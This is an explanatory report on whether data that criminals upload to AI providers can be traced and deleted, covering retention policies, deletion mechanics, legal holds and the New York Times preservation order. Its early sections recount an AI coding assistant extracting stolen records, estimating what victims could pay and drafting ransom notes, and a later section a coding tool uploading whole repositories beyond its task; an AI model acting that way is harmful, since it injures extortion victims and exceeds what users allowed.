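# Can a victim's data be recalled from an AI provider after criminals have used it there?

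## How a victim's data enters an AI service and where copies are made

Most people who use a chatbot, an image generator or an AI coding tool are using a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers. The company (the provider) receives whatever its users type or upload and stores much of it. Some of those users are criminals who upload other people's data. They may want stolen files sorted, or private photographs turned into sexual images, as users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, have done. The victim is the person or organisation whose data was uploaded, and usually has no account with the provider. Recall means finding every copy of that data that the provider holds or has passed on, then removing it or restricting access to it.

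### The August 2025 extortion case

The best-documented case so far comes from investigators at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. Claude Code is a coding assistant that reads files, writes programs and carries out commands on the user's own computer, while the model behind it runs on Anthropic's servers. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied their files and threatened to publish them, rather than encrypting their computers as ransomware gangs do.

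The stolen material included social security numbers, bank account details, patient records, login credentials and documents that fall under US arms-export rules. Claude Code pulled out thousands of individual records and organised them for sale or blackmail. It also analysed the victims' financial data to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes with exact financial figures and employee counts. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage of its report, but says in another passage, and in its shorter summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), that some exceeded $500,000.

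To set a ransom from a company's accounts, the model has to receive at least the relevant parts of them. The rest can stay on the criminal's machine. If Claude Code writes a script that sorts a million rows there, Anthropic's servers receive the script and whatever it prints, but not the million rows. Anthropic gives no figure for how much of the stolen data passed through its systems. I think it probably holds some whole files, fragments of many others, and many summaries and tables that the model wrote.

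In its account of its response, Anthropic says it banned the accounts, built a classifier (an automated screening tool) for this kind of activity, and shared technical indicators with partners and authorities. It does not say there what happened to the stolen records on its own servers.

The Hacker News described another case from the same report, in which a member of a cybercrime forum used Claude to go through logs from password-stealing malware and build profiles of the people in them. Between December 2025 and February 2026, hackers took millions of citizens' records from nine Mexican government agencies, and they used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). The records included tax and voter information, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive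 Mexican Data* (2026). A Mexican voter who wanted those records back would have to approach Anthropic and OpenAI separately.

### One upload, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a criminal breaks into a clinic's network and copies 40,000 patient records. On day 3 after the break-in, the criminal pastes the records into a chatbot and asks which patients would pay most to keep their diagnosis quiet. On day 45, the clinic learns that this happened but little else about it.

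The pasted records and the question together make up the prompt, which is everything a user sends to the model for one answer. The criminal could also have sent it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another (the ICO's *Annex III*, a glossary from the UK's data-protection regulator, formally defines the term). The model then computes its answer using its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. During training, the developer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts a very large set of examples well. Answering a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the patients' records can enter them only if somebody later puts the chat into a training set.

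Storage is another matter. One upload can leave copies in all of these places, though few uploads will reach every one:

1. The account's chat and file store. The chat sits in the criminal's history until someone deletes it. An uploaded file may have a life of its own: as OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains, deleting a chat does not delete a file that the user saved separately to the account's library. Backups can hold a deleted library file for a while longer.

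2. Memory and search indexes. ChatGPT can pick details out of a chat and save them as "memories" for later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that these can outlast the chat they came from. Developers who use the API can load documents into a vector store, an index that lets software look up passages by meaning, and OpenAI lists that as a separate store in its developer documentation. The same documentation describes short-lived working copies, such as a cache of recently processed prompts and the temporary file systems in which a model runs code.

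3. The abuse-monitoring log. Providers keep prompts and answers for a time so that they can detect and investigate misuse. OpenAI generates such a log by default for all use of its API, and the log can include the verdicts of its classifiers along with the text.

4. Flagged content, meaning whatever a provider's safety systems have marked as a likely breach of its rules. A list of patients with a question about blackmail ought to qualify. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a far longer period for flagged chats than for deleted ones (years against weeks), so the more plainly criminal the upload, the longer the patients' records stay. Investigators may make working copies too. Anthropic's staff wrote a mock ransom note for their summary of the 2025 case "after our analysis of extracted files from the real operation", which suggests that they had some of the stolen files in front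 of them. With photographs, OpenAI scans image uploads for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected images for manual review, even for customers to whom it has promised not to store prompts.

5. Reviewers' copies. People at Google and its contractors read a subset of chats with Gemini, Google's chatbot. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company disconnects a chat from the user's account before it sends the chat to a contractor, and the reviewed copy survives when the user deletes the original. Records cut off from an account in this way are de-identified. For the clinic that word is misleading. The step removes the link to the criminal, while the text still names the patients. A thumbs-up can create one more copy, since Anthropic stores the data associated with a piece of feedback separately and for years.

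6. Other companies' systems. OpenAI shares content with selected service providers. If the criminal connects an outside tool or app to the chatbot, the data that goes there falls under that company's policies. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, where its own staff and systems check prompts and answers for abuse. Unofficial resellers, who pass customers' requests on to a provider, can read and keep whatever goes through them.

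7. Training sets. Anthropic uses consumer chats for training where the account holder allows it, and then keeps a de-identified version in its training pipeline. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. At this stage the records are still text in a file, which staff can in principle find and delete.

8. The weights, if the provider trains a model on that file. Nobody can open the weights and look up row 17,204 of the clinic's records. But models sometimes memorise, which means that they can reproduce particular passages from their training data. Anthropic states that deleting a chat does not take it out of models it has already trained.

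9. The answers. The ranked list of patients exists in the chat store and probably in several of the other places above. It also exists wherever the criminal has saved it. For blackmail this short list may be worth more than the 40,000 records it came from.

### What no provider can recall

The criminal still has the original files. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes how affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group stored stolen data on servers they ran themselves, in Telegram channels that doubled as shop fronts, and in consumer cloud storage. Even if the provider deleted every trace of the clinic's records, copies stored in places like these would remain, and the extortion could continue.

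In some cases the provider may hold very little of the victim's data. The same report describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude to help write a search engine for exposing people affiliated with a political movement. The hacktivist filled it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of justice systems, and put it on the dark web. The rows sat in a database that the hacktivist controlled, and Anthropic does not say how many, if any, appeared in a prompt.

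Criminals can also use AI on stolen data without a provider. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. When they do, no company receives the prompt, so no provider has a log to search or can be asked to recall the data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A criminal does not need a leading model to find the patients in a list who could be blackmailed.

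Recalling data from an AI provider cannot undo the theft or stop criminals from blackmailing a clinic. It is still useful because it can prevent further harm from the provider's copies, such as a contractor reading about a patient's HIV test, a second thief breaking into the logs, or a future model repeating a patient's name and diagnosis.

### The account belongs to the criminal

Providers build their privacy controls for account holders, who can delete chats, clear memories and switch off training. In the clinic's case the account holder is the blackmailer, who has no reason to use these controls to protect the patients and might delete the chat only to destroy evidence.

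Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, users guarantee that they have all the rights needed to provide their input. As between them and OpenAI, they keep their ownership rights in that input and own the output. This does not make the criminal the owner of the patients' records, because a thief has no ownership rights to keep and the clause binds only the user and OpenAI. But in practice, control over the content goes with the account. If OpenAI closes an account, it will normally try to warn the holder in advance so that they can export their content, though an exception would presumably cover a blackmailer. The terms also include a copyright complaints procedure open to outsiders, but complainants are asked to describe where the material is on OpenAI's site. The clinic cannot see the blackmailer's chats, so it could not give that location even if patient records were a copyright matter.

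Sometimes the account belongs to another victim. In the 2026 cases, ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys, the passwords a customer's software uses to identify itself to a provider, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This looked to the provider like the customer's own traffic. If the clinic's records had gone through that key, the only outsider with any control over them would have been a company that had never heard of the clinic. Resellers can also obscure where the data went. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, so a criminal who used it could believe they had put the records into Claude when Anthropic had never received them.

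Data-protection law puts duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data is used, regardless of who owns the account. The clinic is the controller of its patient records. The provider plausibly becomes one too when it keeps the pasted text for its own purposes, such as safety logs or training. That gives the patients somebody to complain to, but it doesn't help the provider find the chat. On day 45 the clinic has no account name and no copy of the prompt. It can offer only a list of 40,000 patients, and sending that would give the provider their data a second time.

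## How long providers keep prompts and files, and what deletion removes

When the clinic learns on day 45 that a criminal pasted its patient records into a chatbot, the provider may already have erased them, or it may plan to keep them for nearly two more years. This depends mostly on the provider's retention terms, its published rules on how long it stores what users send. Companies write these terms for customers who want to know when their own chats will be deleted. The clinic needs them to find out when its records will be deleted and how long it has before the evidence disappears.

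### The published periods

Chat apps store conversations so that users can return to them, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok keep each conversation until the user deletes it. An API call usually needs no lasting record once the answer has been sent, but the provider still keeps the prompts and answers for a fixed time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days for its API. The *FAQ* of SpaceXSI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI, gives the same figure for Grok's API, and Google's *Additional usage policies* gives 55 days for Gemini's.

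Those periods apply to logs, but data that a developer chooses to store lasts longer. OpenAI keeps files and vector stores until the developer deletes them, then takes 30 days to remove a vector store from its servers. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs kept in the developer's own project, separate from the abuse-monitoring log. Google turns these on by default for calls to its Interactions API, and for calls to its Generate Content API in projects created since 26 October 2026. A criminal who runs stolen files through Gemini may therefore leave two copies, and can probably delete only one of them.

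Providers usually say they erase chats deleted in their apps within 30 days, but the exceptions are broad. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to keep deleted data longer "to address fraud and abuse", as quoted in *Data Retention Following User Deletion Request* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. xAI (2025) told Grok users that they could keep chats for as long as they wished. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, a deleted chat is queued for erasure, which may take up to 30 days "except as required by law". The company's privacy policy also allows exceptions for "compliance, or safety purposes", according to ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*. For businesses, SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* make an exception for content the company is "legally required to retain", such as content flagged as a possible breach of its own rules. Breaking a company's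 rules doesn't by itself create a legal duty to keep anything, so the scope of this exception is unclear.

Meta publishes the least about how long it keeps data. Its *Llama API Data Commitments* list four permitted uses of customers' content and describe how Meta encrypts it, but give no retention period. On 21 May 2026 Meta changed the API's terms so that it may also keep content that its systems flag, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) mentions no time limit. For its consumer products, Meta decides case by case how long to keep data, according to policy wording quoted by ConductAtlas, and its reasons for keeping data longer include harm prevention and policy enforcement.

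In the table, a dash means that the company gives no separate rule.

| Service | Default period | After the user deletes | Flagged content | Other exceptions | Page and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes; temporary chats up to 30 days | Within 30 days | No fixed limit | Legal duties; de-identified copies | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Claude app | Until the user deletes | Within 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 | Law; disputes; feedback (5 years) | Anthropic, undated |
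| Gemini app | 18 months, adjustable; temporary chats 72 hours | About 2 months; backups up to 6 | No fixed limit | Human-reviewed chats, up to 3 years | Google, 10 August 2026; Google on deletion, undated |
| Grok app | Until the user deletes | Up to 30 days | No fixed limit | Law; de-identified copies | SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026; xAI, 12 May 2025 |
| Meta's consumer products | Case by case | Case by case | No fixed limit | Legal obligations | ConductAtlas, May 2026 |
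| OpenAI API | Logs up to 30 days; stored files until deleted | Vector stores, 30 days | Longer if needed to protect OpenAI or others | Law; suspected child-abuse images | OpenAI, undated |
| Anthropic API | 30 days; stored files under the customer's control | – | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 | Law; separate agreements | Anthropic, undated |
| Gemini API | 55 days | – | – | Logs in the developer's own project | Google, undated |
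| Grok API | 30 days | – | May be longer | Written agreements | SpaceXSI, 10 October 2026; SpaceXSI, 25 February 2025 |
| Llama API | No period given | – | No fixed limit | Law; Meta's rights under the terms | Meta, undated; ConductAtlas, 21 May 2026 |

Google applies different rules to businesses that use Gemini through Google Cloud. It logs their prompts only when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and keeps those prompts for up to 90 days. For a few models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer and keeps them for up to 30 days.

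### Flagged chats stay longest

When a user deletes an ordinary Claude chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days. If Anthropic's automated systems have flagged the chat as breaking its Usage Policy, the company may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, and the scores those systems gave the chat for up to seven. The same periods apply to business accounts and the API. A flag also overrides the 30-day limit on incognito chats.

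Keeping flagged chats longer works against victims. If a blackmailer pastes patients' records into Claude, the blackmailer's question is likely to get the chat flagged. Anthropic may then keep the records about 24 times as long as a pupil's essay that a teacher pastes in and deletes.

"Up to 2 years" allows Anthropic to delete the chat sooner, so the clinic can't count on the evidence surviving. Anthropic can also keep any chat longer if the law, a dispute or its efforts against violations require it. The classifier scores are probably harmless to the patients, because they don't need to include names. But in the years after the text is deleted, Anthropic might know that it had once caught an extortion attempt and be unable to say whose data was in it.

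The providers generally say they need to keep this material to detect and stop abuse. OpenAI says its logs are necessary to enforce its policies, and it may keep them beyond 30 days where that is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". The clinic's patients are third parties, so OpenAI could cite their protection as a reason to keep their records, and the clause gives them no say in that decision. Google's stated uses of Gemini app data include updating its safety classifiers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company use flagged chats to train models for its own safety team. By contrast, Google says it trains no models on the Gemini API's abuse-monitoring log.

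I find the reason convincing for the criminal's half of the chat. The extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report worked for about a month, and an investigator who could see only the last few days would have missed most of it. The reason is weaker for the patients' half. To recognise the crime, an investigator needs the question about blackmail, the account details and perhaps a sample of the records, but not the rest of them. The best argument for keeping the whole list is that it may be the provider's only record of whose data was there. Anthropic's rule covers inputs and outputs alike, so it treats both halves the same.

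### What happens after someone presses delete

Google has published the most detailed account of deletion, in a description of its cloud storage that Google Cloud last updated in May 2024. Google first removes the data from view. It aims to mark the data for deletion within 24 hours, but the data stays on the disks, and a recovery period of up to 30 days may follow in case somebody deleted it by mistake.

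Google then erases the data from its active systems, the servers that handle live requests. In a large database this happens gradually: the system marks the space as free, and periodic clean-ups rewrite the tables and overwrite the old data. Google allows about two months for this, which is usually enough for two clean-ups.

Deleted chats stay longest in backups, which are snapshots of whole systems that Google makes daily, weekly and monthly. Each snapshot also contains a great deal of other data, so Google waits for it to expire and then overwrites it with a newer one. Google's limit for the whole deletion process is about six months (180 days). It gives similar figures for ordinary Google accounts and warns that outages or bugs can cause delays.

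Cryptographic erasure is a faster method. If a company stores data only in encrypted form, it can destroy the key, which immediately makes every copy under that key unreadable, including copies in backups that haven't expired. The scrambled bytes stay on the disk until something overwrites them, but nobody can turn them back into patient records. However, a company can't destroy a key to delete one chat without also losing every other chat that key protects. Copies under a different key also survive. Google Cloud does not encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customer-managed keys, so those logs stay readable after a customer destroys their own key.

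OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI mostly publish deadlines for deleting data and say little about how they delete it. OpenAI says its backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days.

Deleting a conversation or file does not delete other records made from it. If the criminal loads the clinic's files into an OpenAI vector store so that a program can search them, deleting the conversation leaves the store in place until someone deletes it. If the criminal uploads a document as background knowledge for a custom version of ChatGPT, it stays until the criminal deletes that version. The 30-day promise also excludes de-identified copies at OpenAI and in the Grok app, and Anthropic may keep such copies for up to five years if the account holder allowed training. Some derived records expire on their own, such as OpenAI's cache of processed prompts, which stores the model's intermediate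 calculations in encrypted form for no more than 24 hours.

### What users are told afterwards

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from the account at once and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. It warns that nobody can then restore the chat, even through customer support. In their terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI set a deadline for deletion but do not promise to tell the user when the last copy is gone.

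An administrator who asks one of OpenAI's tools for large organisations for a deleted Library file may get the reply "File not found in workspace". The file has left the workspace, but OpenAI's backups may still contain it, so a user could easily misread the reply as meaning that no copy remains.

After an incident in July 2026, customers had even less information about what happened to their data. A security researcher found that Grok Build, the coding assistant from SpaceXSI (then called SpaceXAI), was sending whole code repositories to a storage bucket that the company controlled. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk promised that everything uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". Axios noted that it was unclear how customers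 could verify this, how long the company had stored the data, or whether anyone had looked at it.

This matters to victims of theft as well as to customers. A criminal who pointed Grok Build at a folder of stolen files might have unknowingly sent the company far more of them than the task required. The promise also shows that a provider can decide to delete data in bulk, without waiting for each account holder to ask. Any stolen files in that bucket should have been deleted with the rest, but their owners had no way to find out that they had been there.

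### The clinic's records, day by day

The table gives the day by which the text of the clinic's records should be gone, counting each period from the upload on day 3. It leaves out legal holds, which require a provider to keep records it would otherwise delete.

| What happens on day 3 | When the text should be gone |
|---|---|
| The criminal uses ChatGPT, Claude or Grok and deletes the chat; no flag | Day 33 |
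| The criminal uses the OpenAI, Anthropic or Grok API and stores nothing; no flag | About day 33 |
| The criminal uses the Gemini API | Day 58 |
| The criminal uses the Gemini app and deletes the chat; no human review | About day 63; backups until about day 183 |
| The criminal leaves the chat in the Gemini app on default settings | Some time after day 550 |
| Anthropic's systems flag the chat, whether or not the criminal deletes it | Up to about day 733 |
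| A human reviewer receives the chat from the Gemini app | Up to about day 1,098 |
| The criminal leaves the chat in ChatGPT, Claude or Grok; no flag | No fixed date |

If the criminal deletes the chat and the classifiers don't flag it, the records are gone from the provider's systems 12 days before the clinic learns they were there. This helps the patients but makes it harder to prove what happened. If the clinic writes to the provider on day 45 and is told there is nothing to delete, it cannot tell whether the provider erased the records on time or missed them in a poor search.

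With the Gemini API, the clinic would have only 13 days left before the log expires. In that time, its administrator would have to find the right address at Google and persuade someone there to look at the log.

Many criminals will not delete the chat. An unflagged chat in ChatGPT, Claude or Grok stays for as long as the account exists. SpaceXSI may delete a Grok account after 120 days without activity, but doesn't say that it will.

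### What a ban does to the account's data

Under the published terms, a provider that bans the blackmailer doesn't necessarily delete the chats. SpaceXSI reserves the right to suspend, cancel or delete an account, and each affects the data differently. Suspension locks the criminal out but may leave every chat in place. Google's terms let it close a user's access to the Gemini API and other Google services, but Google doesn't say there what happens to the logs. In their retention articles, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how long it keeps a banned user's chats.

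The closest rule to one for banned accounts covers people who close their own. OpenAI treats closing an account like deleting a chat and schedules the data for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it. If a ban worked the same way, OpenAI could probably keep most of the relevant data, since extortion is a very clear security reason.

The retention period for flagged content presumably still applies to flagged chats, but it is unclear how long the provider keeps everything else in the account. A classifier might catch the ransom note and miss an earlier chat in which the criminal only asked for help tidying a spreadsheet that contained the patients' names. Once the ban takes effect, the criminal can no longer delete that chat, and no published rule specifies when the provider will.

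## When the provider must keep the material as evidence

Most of the clinic's patients would probably want the provider to erase the blackmailer's chat at once, but police investigating the blackmail would want the provider to keep it. The chat may be the only record that connects the stolen files to a particular account, time and internet address. The clinic may also need it to find out which patients to warn or to prove its case in court. Erasing the chat as soon as someone asks would protect the patients' privacy but could also destroy evidence against the blackmailer.

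Sometimes the law settles the question by imposing a legal hold.

### Who can stop a deletion

| Rule | What triggers it | What the provider must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to preserve evidence | A lawsuit against the company, or one it can reasonably expect | Anything relevant to the case | Until the case is over |
| US civil preservation order | A judge's order, usually at one side's request | Whatever the order covers | Until the judge lifts it |
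| US police request, 18 U.S.C. 2703(f) | A request from a government agency | Records the provider already has | 90 days, and 90 more on renewal |
| US child-abuse reports, 18 U.S.C. 2258A(h) | The provider's own report | The contents of the report and related files | One year |
| European Preservation Order, since August 2026 | An order from a judge or prosecutor in an EU country | The data named in the order | 60 days, and 30 more on extension; longer once the authorities have asked for the data itself |

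A US company has a duty to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. It must then suspend any routine deletion of that evidence. If data is lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data can't be replaced, a court can penalise the company under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The court can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The clinic could trigger the duty to preserve evidence by credibly threatening to sue the provider. If the clinic only wants to sue the blackmailer, the provider isn't a party to the case and generally has no duty to keep anything until it receives a subpoena or a court order.

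The police can act faster. Under section 2703(f), an officer can require a communications or "remote computing" service to preserve records while the police apply for a warrant or court order. The officer doesn't need a judge's approval, and the provider hands nothing over at this stage. AI providers plausibly count as remote computing services, because the term covers storing or processing data for the public. The provider only has to preserve what it still has. A request on day 45 would save a chat in the Gemini API's log that would otherwise expire on day 58, but it couldn't bring back a ChatGPT conversation that OpenAI had erased on day 33. The clinic can't make the request itself, so on day 45 it should try to persuade the police to send one that day.

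Providers that find apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, a national reporting service run by a US non-profit. The report counts as a request to preserve the material, for a period that Congress extended from 90 days to a year in 2024. The provider must also keep other easily accessible files that give context, store everything securely, and limit staff access to what the duty requires. It may keep the material longer to help prevent child exploitation. If a criminal turns a child's school photograph into a sexual image and the provider reports it, the child's family can't get the provider's copy erased for at least a year. No such hold begins automatically when the victim is an adult, or when the stolen data is a patient list.

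Article 17(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits people's right to have their data erased. A controller can refuse to erase data to the extent that it needs the data for legal claims, or must keep it under EU law or the law of an EU member state. The first exception allows the controller to keep the data but doesn't require it to. The second covers only European law, so an American court order doesn't qualify by itself.

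### The New York Times case

The best-known legal hold on AI chats came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products, and other publishers filed similar suits. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT's logs, which might show the chatbot repeating their articles. OpenAI replied that it had no way to keep only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work, which the publishers now say was false.

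Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without an order. On 13 May 2025, in the order *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang told the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

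The order suspended deletion for people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, including temporary chats, and most use of the API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers whose prompts OpenAI had agreed not to store. According to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI did not tell users until 5 June, more than three weeks after the order. A few users tried to join the case to protect their chats, but the court rejected their requests because they weren't parties to it, according to the news report *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users’ deleted chats*.

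On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused OpenAI's request to reconsider the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The same inference is even stronger for a blackmailer. If the clinic's blackmailer had used a free ChatGPT account that June and deleted the chat, the order would have preserved the evidence, but it would also have kept the patients' records on OpenAI's servers without the clinic or the patients knowing.

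OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the order by proposing an "AI privilege" that would treat talking to a chatbot like talking to a lawyer or doctor. But at least one judge, Jed Rakoff, has held that documents a user made with Claude were not confidential, partly because Anthropic reserves the right in its privacy policy to disclose user data, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Victims of extortion have some reason to prefer Rakoff's approach, because a new privilege could give criminals another way to keep their chats out of court. That risk would depend largely on whether the privilege had an exception for crime, as attorney-client privilege does.

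### How the order ended

The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang approved on 9 October, allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep new chats from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had listed. The agreement sets no end date for either requirement.

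The European exception depends on where the user was. OpenAI would have had to keep a German clinic's records if a criminal in Texas had pasted them in, but it could have deleted a Texan clinic's records pasted in by a criminal in Germany. This makes sense for protecting users' privacy, but it is close to arbitrary for victims.

### The 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with private details removed. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Even chats unrelated to the publishers' work could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the exception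 in US copyright law that it says covers its training.

Stein upheld this on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein found that the smaller sample, the removal of private details and a protective order restricting the use of the chats gave users enough protection. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein considered that case different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications", as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker.

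A thief stole the records of the clinic's patients and typed them into ChatGPT. Because the patients submitted nothing themselves, they resemble the people on the secret recordings more than they resemble ChatGPT's users. A court that followed Stein's reasoning would have to give the patients more protection than it gives the account holder.

De-identification normally separates a chat from its account, but here OpenAI's software also masked private details in the text. The sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. Wang said the data was unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January. The heavier redaction would have protected the clinic's patients well, but it might have stopped an investigator from working out whose records they were. Lighter redaction risks leaving patients identifiable. The commentary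 *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls "anonymized data" a "gibberish term" because people can often trace it back to individuals with a little work. Removing the name of a patient with a rare diagnosis in a small town might do very little to hide their identity.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after removing identifying details under a procedure agreed with the publishers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases, published extracts from the ruling.

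### Where the case stands

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In the *News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions Against OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company kept deleting chats after Wang's order and, as a result, had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats in the sample. Wang had already said at a February hearing that there was an issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". OpenAI denies blocking the publishers' access to evidence and says they are trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

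In September both sides asked Stein to rule on fair use and related claims without a trial. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. Five days later he had not yet ruled, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. An appeal could add years, and OpenAI may have to keep the chats it set aside in 2025 until the case ends.

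### Quarantine

A provider can quarantine the clinic's records by keeping a sealed copy only as evidence and deleting all other copies.

OpenAI did part of this with the chats covered by Wang's order. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it said it had put them in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. Under the GDPR, victims can themselves ask for a similar measure, called restriction. They can do so if a controller has used their data unlawfully, or if it no longer needs the data but they need it for a legal claim. The controller can then store the data, but without the victim's consent it can use it only for legal claims, to protect other people's rights or for an important public interest. It must warn the victim before lifting the restriction.

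For the clinic, the provider would copy the blackmailer's chat, the uploaded files and the account's login records into a package stored separately. It would compute a fingerprint of the package, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and give it to the police. It would then encrypt the package with a key used for nothing else, so that destroying the key later would erase only that case, including any backups of the package. After that, the provider would no longer need the records in its chat store, its reviewers' files or its training sets.

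Whoever holds the key can read the evidence or destroy it. OpenAI held the keys to its own quarantine while it was the defendant, and it did not say who audited the team. An outside custodian could hold part of the key, so that neither the custodian nor the provider could open the package alone. But if the custodian loses its part, nobody can open the package. The rule about who may look should also apply to the provider's safety staff. If they can open the package whenever they want examples for training a classifier, the patients are hardly better off.

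Under police evidence rules, when storage ends depends on events that the police don't fully control. In England and Wales, the police can keep seized property only for as long as necessary, and can't keep an original for use at trial if a photograph or copy would do. A code of practice also requires investigators to keep relevant material at least until prosecutors drop the case or the court reaches a verdict, and after a conviction at least until the offender leaves custody.

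A provider decides when its own "safety investigation" starts and ends, and some providers set no limit on how long they keep flagged content. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made the general objection in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for." Providers can fairly reply that they don't know when a criminal will return or when the police will ask for the evidence. That uncertainty is a reason to review each case regularly, but it doesn't justify keeping every case indefinitely.

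The end of a legal hold doesn't necessarily lead to erasure either. If the police send their request on day 45 and renew it once, the hold lasts until day 225. Section 2703(f) doesn't require the provider to destroy anything after that, and the provider's ordinary retention schedule applies again. If the blackmailer used Claude and Anthropic's systems flagged the chat, Anthropic could keep the patients' records until about day 733.

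## Zero-retention accounts, resellers and copies held by other companies

A legal hold can preserve only what the provider has stored. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores almost nothing, even when a criminal has broken into the account. Other prompts pass through a reseller or cloud host on their way to the model, and each of those companies can make its own copy.

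### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after responding. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that its staff cannot review the content. Ordinary users can't get these terms. OpenAI approves each API customer individually, and the customer is then responsible for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's rules. Anthropic offers ZDR to organisations that use its API or Claude Code, but not for the Claude chat app, even on its Enterprise plan.

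OpenAI's developer documentation lists exceptions to ZDR. Uploaded files, vector stores and batch jobs stay until the customer deletes them. The 24-hour cache, the retention of suspected child-abuse images and the separate policies of outside tools also apply to ZDR accounts. Billing and usage records remain too, but they contain no prompts.

Whether OpenAI still has a copy therefore depends heavily on how the criminal sent the data. If the clinic's blackmailer pasted the 40,000 patient records into a prompt in a ZDR account on day 3, OpenAI would have no copy by day 5. If the blackmailer uploaded the same list as a file, OpenAI could still have it on day 45.

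The pasted version is good for the patients' privacy, but it leaves the clinic with no evidence and the police with nothing to preserve. The usage records might show that the account was unusually busy on day 3, but they wouldn't show whose data went through it, so the clinic couldn't use them to work out which patients to warn.

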